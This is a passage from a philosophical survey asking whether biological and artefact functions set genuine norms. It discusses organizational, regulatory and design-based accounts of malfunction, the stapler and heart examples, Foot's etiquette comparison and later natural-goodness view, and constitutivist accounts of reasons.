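Mossio and colleagues argue that an organism "must" behave in certain ways because otherwise it would cease to exist, and they conclude that the conditions of its existence are the norms of its activity. A deflationist can accept that a body will die unless its heart pumps. But stopping the heart is equally a way to kill the body. Both statements describe the same dependence, and neither makes survival the standard for judging the heart.

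Flames and hurricanes depend on their own activity too. Mossio and colleagues accept that closure is enough for norms, even without functions, so a flame has norms of a kind. Yet it seems odd to say that a hurricane weakening over land is doing badly at anything.

In a companion paper, *Function as Design versus Function as Usefulness*, Christensen and Bickhard derive the difference between function and dysfunction from the physical asymmetry that it takes work to keep an organism going and none to keep it dead. They also deny that their description of living systems already assumes a norm. The description combines holding together with doing work, and each can occur without the other, since rocks hold together without working and many processes do work without holding themselves together. This answers the charge of circularity but doesn't explain why the state that takes work should be the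 standard. A state can take work to maintain without being the right one, as when a room is kept at forty degrees in winter.

Saborido answers more directly that an organism ought to function in a certain way because this is good for the organism itself. He knows that this invites objections from Hume, who denied that we can derive an "ought" from an "is", and from G. E. Moore, who argued that goodness is never identical with a natural property. If "good for the organism" just means "helps it to survive", his answer only restates the conditional fact. If it means more, Saborido has assumed that survival has value, which biology alone can't establish.

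In *Part II*, Bickhard (2004) argues that Hume's barrier between facts and norms depends on treating definitions as abbreviations. If every new term abbreviates old ones, terms for facts can never yield a term for a norm. In *A Process Model of the Emergence of Representation*, he turns to implicit definition, in which a set of statements fixes a term's meaning without supplying an equivalent phrase, as the axioms of geometry do for "point" and "line". At best, this shows that norms *could* emerge from facts, not that the facts about a bacterium's survival are enough to produce one.

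The missing element may be something in the organism that responds to shortfalls. In *Functions From Regulation*, Schroeder proposes that functions come from regulation, so that a part is supposed to do, roughly, what a regulating system works to make it do. For example, when blood pressure drops, sensors in the arteries trigger nerve signals that make the heart beat faster. Nothing in the body corrects a heart for being too quiet, so present facts about regulation are enough to distinguish the heart's function, pumping, from the thumping sound it also makes. The proposal also doesn't assume that survival is good, because the body makes the correction whether or not anyone values the result.

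But regulators can also go wrong. In people who have had high blood pressure for years, the reflex adjusts to the higher level and then keeps the pressure there. If regulation sets the standard, their hearts are now supposed to maintain a dangerous pressure. To say that the reflex has gone wrong, we need another standard to judge it by, which is much the same problem that Barandiaran found in the two-level account. Regulation also seems to offer little basis for judging the child's septum, a wall that the body builds once and doesn't keep adjusting.

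Barandiaran thinks of norms as transcendental in Kant's sense, meaning that they are conditions that make the organism's existence possible. If an organism exists, its parts must already have met those conditions, so he doesn't need to assume that its existence is good. A living animal can still violate a norm because the conditions apply over time. A starving animal, for example, has met them so far but will soon stop.

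Barandiaran also says that norms aren't causes. A heart's pumping has effects, but the norm that it should pump has none. This is sensible, but it weakens the objection that selection history plays no causal role, because Millikan's norms needn't cause anything either. Barandiaran's account keeps a smaller advantage, because his norms depend on facts about the present body, and a doctor can use those facts to predict what will happen to it.

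The organizational account does seem to supply a standard without assuming that survival is good. Millikan's tapeworm will starve if its hooks don't grip, so we can judge the hooks even if we would like them to fail. There is also a reason to judge a part by whether it aids survival rather than by its other effects, since the part lasts only as long as the system it helps to maintain. The planet's existence does not depend on the European Space Agency's plans in this way. But a deflationist can accept all of this as a description of how an organism's parts depend on one another, and it is no easier than it was with Millikan's account to say what more the normativist is claiming.

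The standard also depends on which system we have in mind. In a human embryo, the cells between the fingers normally die, and if they survive, the child may be born with webbed fingers. A cell that survives there meets its own standard but not the child's. Christensen and Bickhard count cells, organisms, species and even cities as self-maintaining systems, so several standards may apply to the same process at once.

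A stapler doesn't maintain itself. Mossio and colleagues suggest that artefacts differ from organs because a self-maintaining system makes them but they don't depend on it to continue existing. A stapler can lie in a drawer for years. Barandiaran calls the functions of artefacts extrinsic, but allows that artefacts might have intrinsic functions within a wider form of life that includes people and their tools. He doesn't develop the idea.

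## Standards drawn from the purposes of makers and users

A stapler is for fastening paper because people designed and made it for that purpose, so we can identify its function without studying its ancestry. Even a normativist who struggles to say where the standard for a heart comes from can say that a jammed stapler falls short of the purpose it was made for.

But purposes belong to people, so a standard based on them may not be the stapler's own, just as the European Space Agency's plans for a planet are not the planet's own. People also disagree about what they want a thing for, and a stapler's user is rarely its designer.

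### Baker's definition

Lynne Rudder Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, builds the possibility of failure into the idea of an artefact. (She is not the Baker who wrote *The Varieties of Normativity*.) People make tools to achieve practical goals, and they can fail to achieve a goal, so anything with an intended function can also fail to perform it. On her definition, an event is a malfunction of an artefact if and only if it meets two conditions:

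- **(a)** It is a failure to perform the artefact's intended function, where that function is physically possible to perform.
- **(b)** It happens when a competent operator tries to use the artefact for that function, in conditions for which its makers designed it.

Clause (a) excludes things that nobody could have made to work. Every perpetual motion machine has failed, but Baker wouldn't say they malfunctioned. Nor does an amulet meant to make its owner's enemies ill malfunction when they stay healthy. Clause (b) excludes a car that has run out of petrol, and a computer that does nothing because its operator is two years old.

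This leaves many kinds of fault. A locksmith may choose the wrong material, such as soft metal for a key, or a builder may put too much sand in the mortar. The design may be bad, as with the Ford Pinto, whose petrol tank could explode in a collision. Or something may damage a sound structure, as happened to the space shuttle *Columbia* during its launch in 2003.

The stapler with its spring in backwards meets both conditions when a clerk loads it, presses it and gets no staple. But "physically possible" in clause (a) is unclear. If it means possible for this stapler as it now is, no jammed stapler could malfunction. If it means that *something* could perform the function, too many things count as malfunctioning. De Ridder imagines a mad designer who builds what he intends to be a spacecraft out of matchsticks. Spaceflight is possible, so the matchsticks would be a malfunctioning spacecraft.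 We could require instead that something built to the same design could perform the function. That excludes the matchsticks, but it also excludes any artefact that fails because of its design, and Baker counts bad design as a source of malfunction.

Under clause (b), an artefact malfunctions only during use, so a stapler with a backwards spring isn't malfunctioning while it lies in a drawer. *Malfunctioning Artifacts* (Toyoshima and Jansen, 2025) repeats a useful distinction of Ludger Jansen's for such cases. A car whose ignition plug is soaked in fuel *has a malfunction* even if nobody wants to drive it, but it *is malfunctioning* only when someone tries to start it and fails. People who call a stapler defective usually mean that it has a malfunction. The clause also works badly for artefacts that have no operator. If a smoke alarm stays silent during a fire while the family sleeps, it has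 surely malfunctioned, though nobody was trying to use it in any ordinary sense.

### Real, but dependent on minds

Baker holds that functions and malfunctions, like debts and driving licences, could not exist in a world where nobody believed, wanted or intended anything. Some metaphysicians conclude that such things are only a matter of how we talk. Her examples are Peter van Inwagen and David Lewis, though as far as she knows Lewis never discussed artefacts directly, so she applies his general views. As she reads van Inwagen, there are no space shuttles, only particles arranged in the shape of one. On Lewis's view, shuttles exist but are nothing more than their bits of matter. On both views, *Columbia*'s break-up was only a rearrangement of particles, and it was a malfunction only because of our concepts and interests.

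Baker replies that matter can constitute an artefact without being identical to it. Wood and steel constitute a hammer when they have the right shape and somebody intends to pound things with them. The hammer is a new object, and it couldn't exist without its function. When *Columbia* broke up, a shuttle ceased to exist, although its particles still existed. She concludes that if hammers and shuttles are part of the world, so are their malfunctions. She also objects to treating only mind-independent things as real, because that puts carburettors in the same class as after-images.

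Baker is right that something can depend on minds without being imaginary. A debtor can't escape a debt by pointing out that debts depend on people's beliefs. But we don't need her metaphysics to reach this conclusion about staplers. Even if a broken stapler is only some bits of metal, somebody still intended those bits to fasten paper, and they don't. A deflationist can accept this fact and ask why it amounts to more than a mismatch between an object and an intention. Baker doesn't answer that question, and she says she has no theory of normativity.

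### Franssen on whose reasons count

Franssen, in *The normativity of artefacts* (2006), does have an answer. He borrows the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's idea that a normative fact is a fact about the relevance of other facts. That it is raining is an ordinary fact. That the rain gives someone a reason to take an umbrella is a normative one. Franssen then asks what reasons people have in mind when they call an artefact good or defective. If K is a kind of artefact, and "K-ing" is what people use it to do, his analysis of malfunction amounts to this:

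> To call *x* a malfunctioning K is to say that some of *x*'s features give a person who wants the result of K-ing a reason not to use *x* to get it.

Whether a thing is malfunctioning depends on its history as well as its physical condition. A sugar cube can't fly anyone from Amsterdam to Dublin, but it isn't a malfunctioning aeroplane, because nobody designed it as an aeroplane.

On this analysis the reasons belong to users. A stapler can't have a reason to do anything, because it doesn't act for reasons. Franssen therefore says that "the stapler ought to staple", taken literally, is a category mistake. He suggests that the speaker means she is justified in expecting it to staple, perhaps because engineers tested the model or the manufacturer promised it would work.

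Suppose the stapler with the backwards spring is on an office desk. Mara has to bind a report, so the spring gives her a reason to look for another stapler. Tom only wants something heavy to put on his papers, so the spring gives him no reason to choose anything else. Franssen gives the similar example of a burnt-out iron, which makes a better paperweight than a working one because nobody will need it to iron a shirt. Tom's paperweight is still a malfunctioning stapler, though, because he has a reason not to use it *for stapling*, even if he never wants to staple anything.

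A reason of this kind isn't always decisive. A bank robber whose gun is jammed may still do well to wave it around. There can also be reasons not to use an artefact that has nothing wrong with it, as when a twelve-year-old has an excellent reason not to drive a good car to school. To separate such cases from faults, Franssen adds that the user must know the artefact's "use plan", which specifies how to get the intended result, and must have the abilities and be in the circumstances that the plan assumes. If Mara hasn't loaded the stapler, her failure to bind the report doesn't show that the stapler is defective.

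The analysis explains why malfunctions matter to people, but it does not easily distinguish defective things from useless ones. A banana gives Mara as good a reason as the stapler does to bind her report some other way. Franssen accepts that calling something neither a K nor a substitute for one also expresses a reason not to use it for K-ing. For him, the stapler differs from the banana in that somebody designed the stapler for stapling. But that is a historical fact, which a deflationist can accept. Since the user's reason is the same in both cases, it can't be what makes the stapler defective.

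Franssen could reply that the stapler's history matters to users in another way. On his view, knowing that something is a stapler gives Mara a reason to believe it will be useful for stapling, which nobody would expect of a banana. Calling the stapler defective therefore warns her not to rely on something she would otherwise have good reason to rely on. This difference is real, but it concerns what people should believe and do, and it places no obligation on the stapler itself.

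In his later chapter *The Goodness and Kindhood of Artefacts* (2013), Franssen contrasts a nutcracker with a rock that happens to crack nuts well. People have a reason to use either, but only the nutcracker is good as a nutcracker. The rock is at most a good rock for cracking nuts. He takes design to determine an artefact's function, and notes that philosophers dispute whether use can also determine it.

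### One notion of function or two

If staplers can malfunction and Davies is right that hearts can't, something has to give. In an abstract published by the Konrad Lorenz Institute, Franssen sees two ways out:

1. There are two quite different notions of function. The one that applies to artefacts is normative, and the one that applies to organs isn't.
2. There is a single notion of function, which isn't normative. Judgements that something works well or badly need a separate explanation, presumably in terms of human purposes.

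The first option doesn't change what we say about staplers, but it makes the similarity between medicine and repair work hard to understand. A cardiologist and a mechanic both find faults by working out what each part contributes and which part isn't contributing it. If the first option were right, they would be using the same words for different things without noticing.

On the second option, a stapler's function could be to contribute to fastening paper, and a heart's to contribute to circulating blood. We would call either one defective if it failed, because somebody wants the result. A patient wants his blood to circulate, so a heart that doesn't pump is bad from his point of view. A tapeworm's hooks that can't grip would be defective only if somebody wanted the tapeworm to thrive. A jammed stapler no longer plays its causal role, but its designer's intention could preserve its function.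 A heart has no designer, so if it stopped, its function would need some other source, such as selection history.

Franssen's analysis of artefacts partly fits both options, so it doesn't settle which to choose. Franssen derives norms from users' goals, which fits the second option. The first option fits Franssen's claim that even "this is a stapler" is normative, because the statement gives people a reason to believe that the thing will be useful.

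John Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) makes the broader claim that *all* functions are relative to the interests of observers. Biologists discover that hearts pump and that pumping keeps animals alive, but on Searle's view they can call pumping the heart's function only because they already assume that survival is valuable. If we valued praising God with thumping noises above all else, thumping would be the heart's function, and louder hearts would be better.

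Searle's view explains why it is hard to find a standard in the physical facts about a heart. But Millikan and Barandiaran can both distinguish pumping from thumping without mentioning anyone's values. Searle can answer that they have identified an important effect of hearts, and that calling its absence a *failure* still requires somebody to care. That answer is plausible if "failure" implies that something bad has happened. The answer is less plausible if "failure" means only that the heart doesn't do what its function requires, since Millikan's tapeworm can fail in that sense even when everyone is glad that it does.

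Searle's view is also incomplete for artefacts, because he doesn't specify whose interests count. If Tom's interest alone determined the stapler's function, it would now be an excellent paperweight and nothing else. To say that it is also a defective stapler, Searle would need to give some weight to what its designer or other people want. Kroes (2012), in *Proper functions and technical artefact kinds*, leaves Searle's theory out of his discussion because it doesn't explicitly deal with proper functions.

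### Norms for the artefact itself

Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, thinks that norms apply to artefacts as well as people. A sheet of A4 paper ought to measure 210 by 297 millimetres, and a new car ought to pass certain crash tests. An inspector who applies such a norm to a car is evaluating the car, regardless of her opinion of its engineers. Vaesen considers two ways to explain these norms away and finds problems with both.

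Saying that a pen ought to write is different from merely expecting it to write. We also expect a pen to fall when we drop it, but if it floated, nobody would call it a bad pen. Conversely, a driver who finds that she has left her lights on all day may be nearly certain that the car won't start and still say that it ought to.

The other is to treat the norm as a duty of the designer, who should have made something that works. This fits a new car that explodes when the driver turns the key, but not an old car that has worn out, since nobody has ever designed a car that lasts for ever. The old car is a poor means of transport even if its designers did everything they should have.

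The old car is a problem for Franssen's account of "ought", because its owner has no good evidence that it will start and nobody has promised her that it will. But it isn't a problem for his account of malfunction, since the worn-out engine gives anyone who needs to travel a reason not to use that car. The flat battery is a weaker example. Franssen says that when a torch has a flat battery, the failure is in its circumstances rather than in the torch, and Baker says much the same of the car without petrol.

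Vaesen's own proposal draws on Daniel Dennett's idea that we can predict what a designed thing will do by assuming that it does what its designers had in mind. If a machine is to count as an adder, Vaesen says, it ought to display eleven when someone enters seven and four. Taken strictly, this implies that a machine that displays ten isn't an adder at all, so it can't be a defective one. Cummins's definition had the same problem. Vaesen avoids it in his conclusion by saying that an artefact must perform its role to be a *well-functioning* artefact of its type. But then the "ought" sets only a formal standard for being a well-functioning adder. Vaesen thinks that whether these norms are genuine is a minor question that can wait, and he keeps them because they help us understand engineering.

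### Who is responsible when it fails

Scheele (2006), in *Social Norms in Artefact Use*, looks for the standard in the society that uses the artefact. He notes that people regularly stand on chairs to reach things, but this doesn't make being stood on one of a chair's proper functions. Someone who stands on a swivel chair and falls off has only himself to blame, but if his car won't start when he tries to drive it, he may be able to blame the manufacturer or the mechanic.

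For Scheele, the difference is that driving cars belongs to a social institution, which he defines as a stable pattern of action that society enforces. He takes an artefact's proper function to be the use that such an institution supports with rights and obligations. This also explains why not every lost capacity is a malfunction. A car fitted with a cleaner engine contributes less to global warming, but it isn't malfunctioning, because nobody has a right to have it warm the planet.

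Scheele compares the reasons involved with what the philosopher Joseph Raz calls exclusionary reasons. A soldier whose officer orders him to take a civilian's van has a reason to obey and also a reason to set aside his own view of whether taking it is a good idea. An artefact's proper function is less strict than an order. Nobody minds if Tom puts the stapler on his papers, and people often admire inventive uses. But a person who departs from the proper use generally gives up the right to blame someone else if something goes wrong.

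This is a good account of liability, but liability seems to follow from malfunction rather than explain it. A buyer can demand a refund because her stapler is defective, and it would be odd to explain the defect by her right to a refund. Someone who invents a device for her own use can't demand a refund, and no institution yet supports its use, but one of its parts may still break.

De Ridder leaves the source of an artefact's norms to a theory of function, not to the explanation of how the artefact works, and chooses a theory by Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas. On their theory, a person is justified in ascribing a function to an artefact, relative to a plan for using it, if three things are true:

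1. She believes that the artefact has a certain capacity and that this capacity helps the plan to succeed.
2. She can justify these beliefs, whether by experience, other people's testimony or a technical explanation.
3. The people who developed the plan chose the artefact for that capacity and told others about the plan.

The matchstick spacecraft fails the second condition, since nobody could justify believing that it will fly. A broken telephone is a harder case. If a practical joker secretly removes the microphone, the owner can still justify her belief that the phone works, so she is right to ascribe to it the function of carrying her voice. But once she discovers the joke, she no longer believes that it can carry her voice, so by the first condition she would have to stop ascribing the function as soon as she learned that the phone was broken.

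De Ridder therefore lets her believe that the phone *should* have the capacity, or that it would have had it without the joker's interference. The first version uses "should", the word that the theory was supposed to explain. He explains this "should" by what the designers communicated about the phone, so the standard depends on their word and on the public's right to rely on it. He gives the example of a father whose car has always lulled his child to sleep. If it doesn't work one night, the father can say that it ought to have worked, but only on the basis of past experience. If the car won't start, he can also appeal to the engineers who built it for transport. That appeal is a claim on the engineers, so here too the obligation falls on people.

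### When makers, users and society disagree

Most staplers are designed, sold and used for stapling. Theories that base function on the purposes of designers, users or society give different answers only when those purposes differ. Kroes imagines a community that has stopped ironing with flatirons and uses them all as door stops. He distinguishes the function that makes something a flatiron from the function that is proper in current use. In that community, ironing a shirt would, paradoxically, be an accidental function of a flatiron.

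Toyoshima and Jansen try to cover both things that people make and things that they merely use. On their account, a clay pot malfunctions if someone intends to use it for its maker's purpose and it fails to serve that purpose. A pebble can also malfunction if someone intends to use it as a paperweight and it doesn't hold the papers down. In both cases, the norm comes from the intention to use the thing. Franssen disagrees, saying that if he can't open a tin of paint with a screwdriver, the screwdriver isn't a malfunctioning tin-opener.

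These definitions imply different answers to the question whether a thing is malfunctioning:

| Case | Baker | Franssen | Scheele | Toyoshima and Jansen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's jammed stapler, which he uses only as a paperweight | Only when someone tries to staple | Yes | Yes | Only when someone intends to staple |
| An electric iron that no longer heats, where everyone uses irons as door stops | Only when someone tries to iron | Yes | No | Only when someone intends to iron |
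| A pebble that a gust of wind blows off some papers | No | No | No | Yes |

The pebble case counts against the unifying account because nothing is wrong with the pebble, and Toyoshima and Jansen themselves blame the gust. They also allow that a pot may malfunction because its user holds the handle badly, which Baker rules out by requiring a competent operator. Because their account lets any intention set the standard, it does not distinguish a defective thing from a sound thing in difficult circumstances.

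The case of the iron is harder to decide. Scheele argues that designers can determine functions only because society gives them that power, so society can also take it away. That seems right about what a shopkeeper owes her customers, since a customer in that community who buys an iron as a door stop can't complain that it doesn't heat. But a historian who wants to know whether the iron is in its original condition would call it broken, and she wouldn't be misunderstanding local customs. The shopkeeper and the historian agree about the iron but judge it by different people's purposes.

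Even the designer's purpose can be hard to determine. De Ridder mentions that manufacturers apparently design light bulbs to stop working after a certain number of hours, so someone might argue that wearing out is part of what a bulb is for. Suppose a company secretly designs a stapler to jam after a year so that customers will buy another. Franssen says that a trick cigar isn't a malfunctioning cigar, because its makers never designed it as a cigar, and the company's lawyer might make a similar argument about the stapler. The customer can reply that the company sold it to her as a device for fastening paper and said nothing about a time limit. On de Ridder's account she has the better case, because the stapler's function depends on what its designers told people about it as well as on what they intended.

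## Whether a functional standard gives anyone a reason

The customer whose stapler jams after a year has good reasons to complain, because she has papers to fasten and the company misled her. Functions would have authority if the stapler's failure alone gave her or anyone else a reason to act. Many philosophers think that the failure alone gives no one such a reason, and their best-known argument comes from a paper about morality and etiquette.

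### Foot's comparison with etiquette

Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), starts from Kant's view that some uses of "should" depend on what a person wants or would benefit from. If we tell a traveller he should take a certain train because we think he is going home, we withdraw the advice when we learn that he isn't. Kant called this kind of "should" hypothetical. We don't withdraw a moral "should" when we learn that someone doesn't care about doing right, and Kant called moral requirements categorical.

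Foot points out that we don't withdraw the "should" of etiquette either. Someone who receives an invitation written in the third person should answer it in the third person, even if he thinks the rule is nonsense. A club secretary may tell a member that he shouldn't bring ladies into the smoking room. If the member says he is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him, the secretary won't take it back, because the rule still applies. But the member may have no reason to obey it. Etiquette, Foot says, has no "automatic reason-giving force".

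Foot concluded that morality might be no different. A man who sees no reason to be moral may be a villain, but she denied that he must be irrational, since he needn't be defeating any purpose of his own. Many readers find this hard to believe about morality, but the same point is much easier to believe about staplers. "A stapler should staple" stays true when nobody wants anything stapled, but the smoking room rule also still applies to the departing member, and it gives him no reason to follow it.

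Later philosophers gave the distinction various names. Finlay reports that David Copp contrasted "generic" with "authoritative" normativity in 2007, and that Tristram McPherson wrote of "formal" and "robust" normativity in 2011. In these terms, Foot's argument shows that a standard can be formal without being authoritative, but it doesn't show that functional standards lack authority, because they might have something club rules lack.

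Foot also explains why moral rules seem to bind us more tightly than manners do. Parents and teachers enforce moral rules more strictly, so we come to feel that we *have to* obey them. She compares this feeling to feeling as if one is falling without believing one is moving downwards. Davies similarly explains our sense that hearts are supposed to pump as a habit of expectation.

### A gene that destroys rival sperm

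A male fruit fly normally passes each of his two copies of a chromosome to about half his offspring. A cluster of genes called Segregation Distorter upsets this balance by destroying the sperm that carry the other copy. Suppose a male with one copy of the distorter starts with 1,000 developing sperm, half of which carry it, and the distorter destroys 490 of the other 500. Of the 510 sperm left, 500 carry the distorter, so about 98% of his offspring inherit it.

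The distorter can spread even if it harms the flies. If an ordinary male fathers 100 offspring, about 50 inherit any particular copy of the chromosome. If a male with the distorter fathers only 60 because he loses sperm, about 59 of them inherit the distorter.

On the selected-effects account, the distorter's function is to destroy rival sperm, because today's copies exist as a result of earlier copies spreading this way. If a mutation leaves one copy unable to destroy sperm, that copy is defective by this standard. But no one seems to have a reason to regret the defect. The fly may have more offspring without a working distorter. The gene has no interests, and a geneticist who notices the mutation has no reason to repair it unless she needs a working distorter for an experiment.

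Hoping to shrink the populations that spread malaria, researchers have engineered mosquitoes with such a gene, which damages sperm carrying an X chromosome so that nearly all the offspring are male. A health worker in a malarial region has a good reason to want the gene to work, but that reason comes from malaria. She would have that reason even if the gene damaged sperm by accident.

A normativist could reply that the distorter has no real function because it doesn't help the fly. An organizational theorist would say this, since destroying sperm doesn't maintain the fly's body. But a part can also harm its owner by doing what selection favoured it for. Burelli's *Norms from Nature* (2019) gives the example of a polar bear at the equator, whose fur has the function of keeping in heat and kills the bear by doing so.

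We could count only the functions that benefit the organism at the time. A zookeeper who cares about the bear would then have a reason to look after its fur in the Arctic but not at the equator. But the bear's welfare would explain both why she has a reason in the Arctic and why she has none at the equator. Once she knows how the fur affects the bear, learning what the fur is *for* doesn't seem to give her any further reason.

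### Good of its kind

Functions may set real standards even if they lack authority. Peter Geach argued in 1956 that "good" works like "big" rather than like "red". We can find out separately that something is red and that it is a car, but we can't do this with "big" and "flea", because a big flea is only big *for a flea*. Similarly, a good heart is good as a heart, and calling it good doesn't imply that its existence is good or that anyone should want it to work.

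Geach also denied that calling something good always recommends it. Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, quotes Geach's remark that someone who didn't care about cricket could still use "good batting wicket" as a pure description. Silverstein adds that calling arsenic a very good poison doesn't recommend using it. He also says that his wife would make a terrible assassin, and that he doesn't think less of her for it.

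In her 2008 book *Normativity*, Judith Jarvis Thomson explains functional standards by saying that, for some kinds of thing, what it is to be one determines what a good one is like. As Finlay describes her view in *Recent Work on Normativity*, this is true of toasters but not of pebbles or smudges. It is also true of tigers, although Thomson doesn't think they have a function. She accepts that a toaster ought to toast and that a pancreas ought to secrete digestive enzymes. According to Finlay, the claim about toasters has no interesting consequences for anybody's reasons.

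Finlay finds it unclear what makes pebbles different from toasters on this view. Thomson says only that being a toaster sets the standard, which is the claim that needed explaining. Theories of function could help explain this, for example by appealing to what ancestral hearts did.

Burge's natural norms also fit this middle position, since they hold regardless of anyone's attitude towards them. A geneticist can determine how much sperm a distorter must destroy to spread, and the answer won't change if she dislikes it. The figure helps her explain why the distorter is common but gives her no reason to help it.

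Kaplan (2018), in *Weightless Normativity*, describes a similar gap between rules and reasons in human practices. People usually eat cereal with milk and a spoon. Eating it dry is merely unusual, but eating it by hand breaks a rule of table manners. For Kaplan, a rule makes a word such as "impolite" apply to what someone does, but it needn't carry any weight in their decision. Someone eating alone may therefore have no reason to follow it.

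"Malfunctioning" might apply to a heart as "impolite" applies to the man. But Kaplan explains the rules of manners, law and language by people's behaviour and attitudes, and nobody's attitudes made pumping the standard for hearts. To use his idea, a normativist has to show that something else, such as selection or self-maintenance, can set the standard for hearts as attitudes do for table manners.

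Silverstein doubts that we should call functional standards normative. A knife made of cotton would be a bad knife, but he argues that this isn't necessarily a reason for a knife-maker to use steel. She has a reason only if somebody needs a knife that cuts, or if she has some other relevant aim. He concludes that "defective knife" just means a knife that doesn't do what knives are for. He accepts Thomson's use of the word "normative" for such claims, as long as nobody expects them to support criticism of what people do.

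### The assassin and the soldier

Burelli thinks functional standards matter more than this suggests. He agrees that they are independent of morality. Hitler's heart was a good heart if it pumped his blood well, even if people had reasons to wish it didn't. But he argues that functional standards can conflict with moral ones and sometimes take priority.

Burelli suggests that an assassin's function is to kill people on demand. If morality forbids killing for money, nobody can be both a good assassin and a good person. He thinks this conflict is easy to resolve, because there shouldn't be any assassins. The case of a soldier is harder. A man who fights only in just wars and obeys all the laws of war still isn't a good soldier if he is hopeless at fighting. If morality forbade harming anyone, nobody could be both a good soldier and a good person. Yet many people think states need soldiers to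 survive, so we can't simply conclude that there shouldn't be any.

These examples show that a person may be unable to meet both standards, but not that each standard gives the person a reason. A father who lets his small daughter beat him at chess can't also play his best, but he may have no reason to play his best. In the soldier's case there do seem to be reasons on both sides, since a country without soldiers may be conquered. But that danger is a reason to have people who can fight, whether or not fighting is anybody's function. If the danger passed, the reason to have good soldiers would disappear, even though the standard for a good soldier would stay the same.

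Burelli considers the objection that his argument is moral "all the way down", because we accept the soldier's standard only when we think soldiers are morally justified. He replies that someone fighting in an unjust war can still be a good soldier. This is true, and it shows that morality doesn't determine what a good soldier is. But the objection was about why the standard *matters*, which the reply doesn't address. He could say more plausibly that it matters because people want to survive, which needn't be a moral concern, but then the reason would come from what people want.

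He also answers the worry that every function would bring its own kind of normativity, making the kinds endless. In his view, functional normativity is one category with many instances, just as prudence is one category although what is prudent differs from person to person. The comparison helps explain how many functions could share one kind of normativity, but prudential advice always concerns somebody's interests, and the standard for a distorter gene needn't.

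### Foot's later view

Foot eventually rejected the comparison between morality and etiquette, as Women in Parenthesis note in their article for teachers (2021) on her earlier paper. In *Natural Goodness* (2001) she argued that moral judgements about people have the same structure as judgements about plants and animals. An oak needs deep roots to stay upright, so an oak with shallow roots is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so there is something wrong with a wolf that eats its share but never joins the hunt. Human beings need to be able to trust one another's promises, so there is something wrong with a person who breaks them whenever it suits him.

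Foot takes the function of a root to be the part it plays in the life of an oak, rather than the effect that selection favoured. The distorter gene therefore poses little problem for her account, since flies don't need it to live as flies do. But an oak has no reason to grow deep roots, so she still has to explain how a defect in a person can involve a reason.

Her answer is that human beings act on reasons and can be defective in how they do so. The promise-breaker's defect is in his will. In 1972 she had treated acting rationally as not defeating one's own purposes, and had asked whether morality could meet that test. In 2001 she no longer accepted the test, and thought that recognising the force of a promise is part of being practically rational for a human being, just as looking after one's own future is.

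John McDowell imagines a wolf that acquires the power of reason and can now ask why it should join the hunt if the others will feed it anyway. We can tell it that wolves need to cooperate and that a wolf is defective if it doesn't. The wolf may agree and still wonder what reason it has to help. A person who knows how much human beings depend on promises can ask the same about keeping his own.

Finlay reports that Foot and Thomson reject the question of what reason anyone has to avoid being defective. Thomson holds that a fact is a reason for someone to act if it helps to show that they would otherwise be a defective member of some relevant kind, such as human being. If that is what a reason is, someone who knows he would be defective if he broke his promise already knows of a reason to keep it, and it makes no sense for him to ask for another. T. M. Scanlon, who thinks reasons can't be explained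 in other terms, similarly says that someone who accepts that he has a conclusive reason can't coherently ask what reason he has.

This reply works only if Foot and Thomson are right about what a reason is. We can sensibly ask what reason there is to be a good assassin, so they need to say why being a good human being is different. It isn't enough to answer that an assassin can find other work whereas nobody can stop being human, because a standard that we can't escape may still give us no reason. For example, we are all mammals for life, but a woman whose ovaries work perfectly doesn't thereby have a reason to have children.

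Foot counts being unable to reproduce as a defect, but she agrees that choosing not to have children needn't be one, because a good human life can include other things. This is sensible, but it makes her view depend on a judgement about what is worthwhile in a human life, which we can't learn just by observing how the species lives.

Eckert (2025) lists common objections to Foot, including that she relies on outdated biology, leaves out the role of reason and ignores the gap between scientific and moral knowledge. He thinks these objections rest on a misunderstanding, because she was never committed to such a crude naturalism. But if biology alone doesn't set the standard for human conduct, Foot's view gives little support to the idea that functions in general provide reasons. An oak's roots and a wolf's hunting both have functions, but only creatures that can act on reasons have any reason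 to avoid their own defects.

### Reasons from what it is to act

Constitutivists try to derive reasons from the nature of action. Silverstein introduces the idea with the example of a ladder. A ladder should have sides because the rungs need something to hold them, and it should have rungs because people need to climb it. If someone asks why a ladder should help people climb, we can only say that this is what ladders are for. Constitutivists hope to end questions about what to do in the same way, by showing what action is for.

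On Christine Korsgaard's version, to act is to make oneself into a single, unified agent, and an action is good if it does this well. Silverstein objects that something that didn't do this at all wouldn't be an action, just as, on Cummins's account, a heart that can't pump doesn't have pumping as its function. Korsgaard replies that something can be more or less of an action. But then the worse someone acts, the less the standard applies to what they do. Peter Railton calls dismissing people in this way "xenophobia, not criticism".

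David Velleman and Paul Katsafanas avoid this problem by distinguishing between having an aim and achieving it. For Velleman, all action aims at understanding what one is doing. Someone who acts with that aim but ends up baffled by his own behaviour has still acted, though badly. Similarly, a stapler that has never worked still counts as a stapler because of its designer's purpose.

It is less clear how an aim provides a reason. When I try to throw a ball of paper into a bin, I succeed if it lands there. Silverstein points out that the aim determines what counts as success, but not whether I have any reason to throw the paper. Katsafanas appeals to the principle that people should try to achieve their ends. But that principle is already a claim about what people should do, and constitutivism was meant to explain such claims without assuming any.

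The principle may also require consistency without giving anyone a reason to act. Finlay describes a woman who intends to get rid of her romantic rival and believes that she can do it only by poisoning her. Many philosophers accept that rationality then requires her to intend to use the poison, but that nothing justifies her in doing so. If they are right, her aim may not give her any reason to poison her rival.

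Kieran Setiya, who rejects constitutivism himself, sets out the argument in a form that shows where it needs help:

1. Agency has a defining aim.
2. A good thing of a kind with a defining function is one that performs it well, so a good agent is one that achieves the aim of agency.
3. Being practically rational is the same as being good as an agent.
4. Being unmoved by a reason is a failure of practical rationality.
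5. So if someone could achieve the aim of agency while ignoring a certain fact, that fact isn't a reason to act.

Silverstein thinks the argument depends mostly on its third step. In the second step, "good agent" means only an agent that does what agents are for, much as a good assassin is one who kills efficiently. The third step equates being a good agent in this sense with being rational, and nothing in the general idea of a function supports that.

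He thinks constitutivists should defend the identification openly, as a theory of what reasons are. He suggests that reasons for action just are the considerations that figure in practical reasoning when it achieves its aim, which would close the gap between aims and reasons. If action aims at self-understanding, for instance, then so does reasoning about how to act, and reasons are whatever helps us achieve that understanding.

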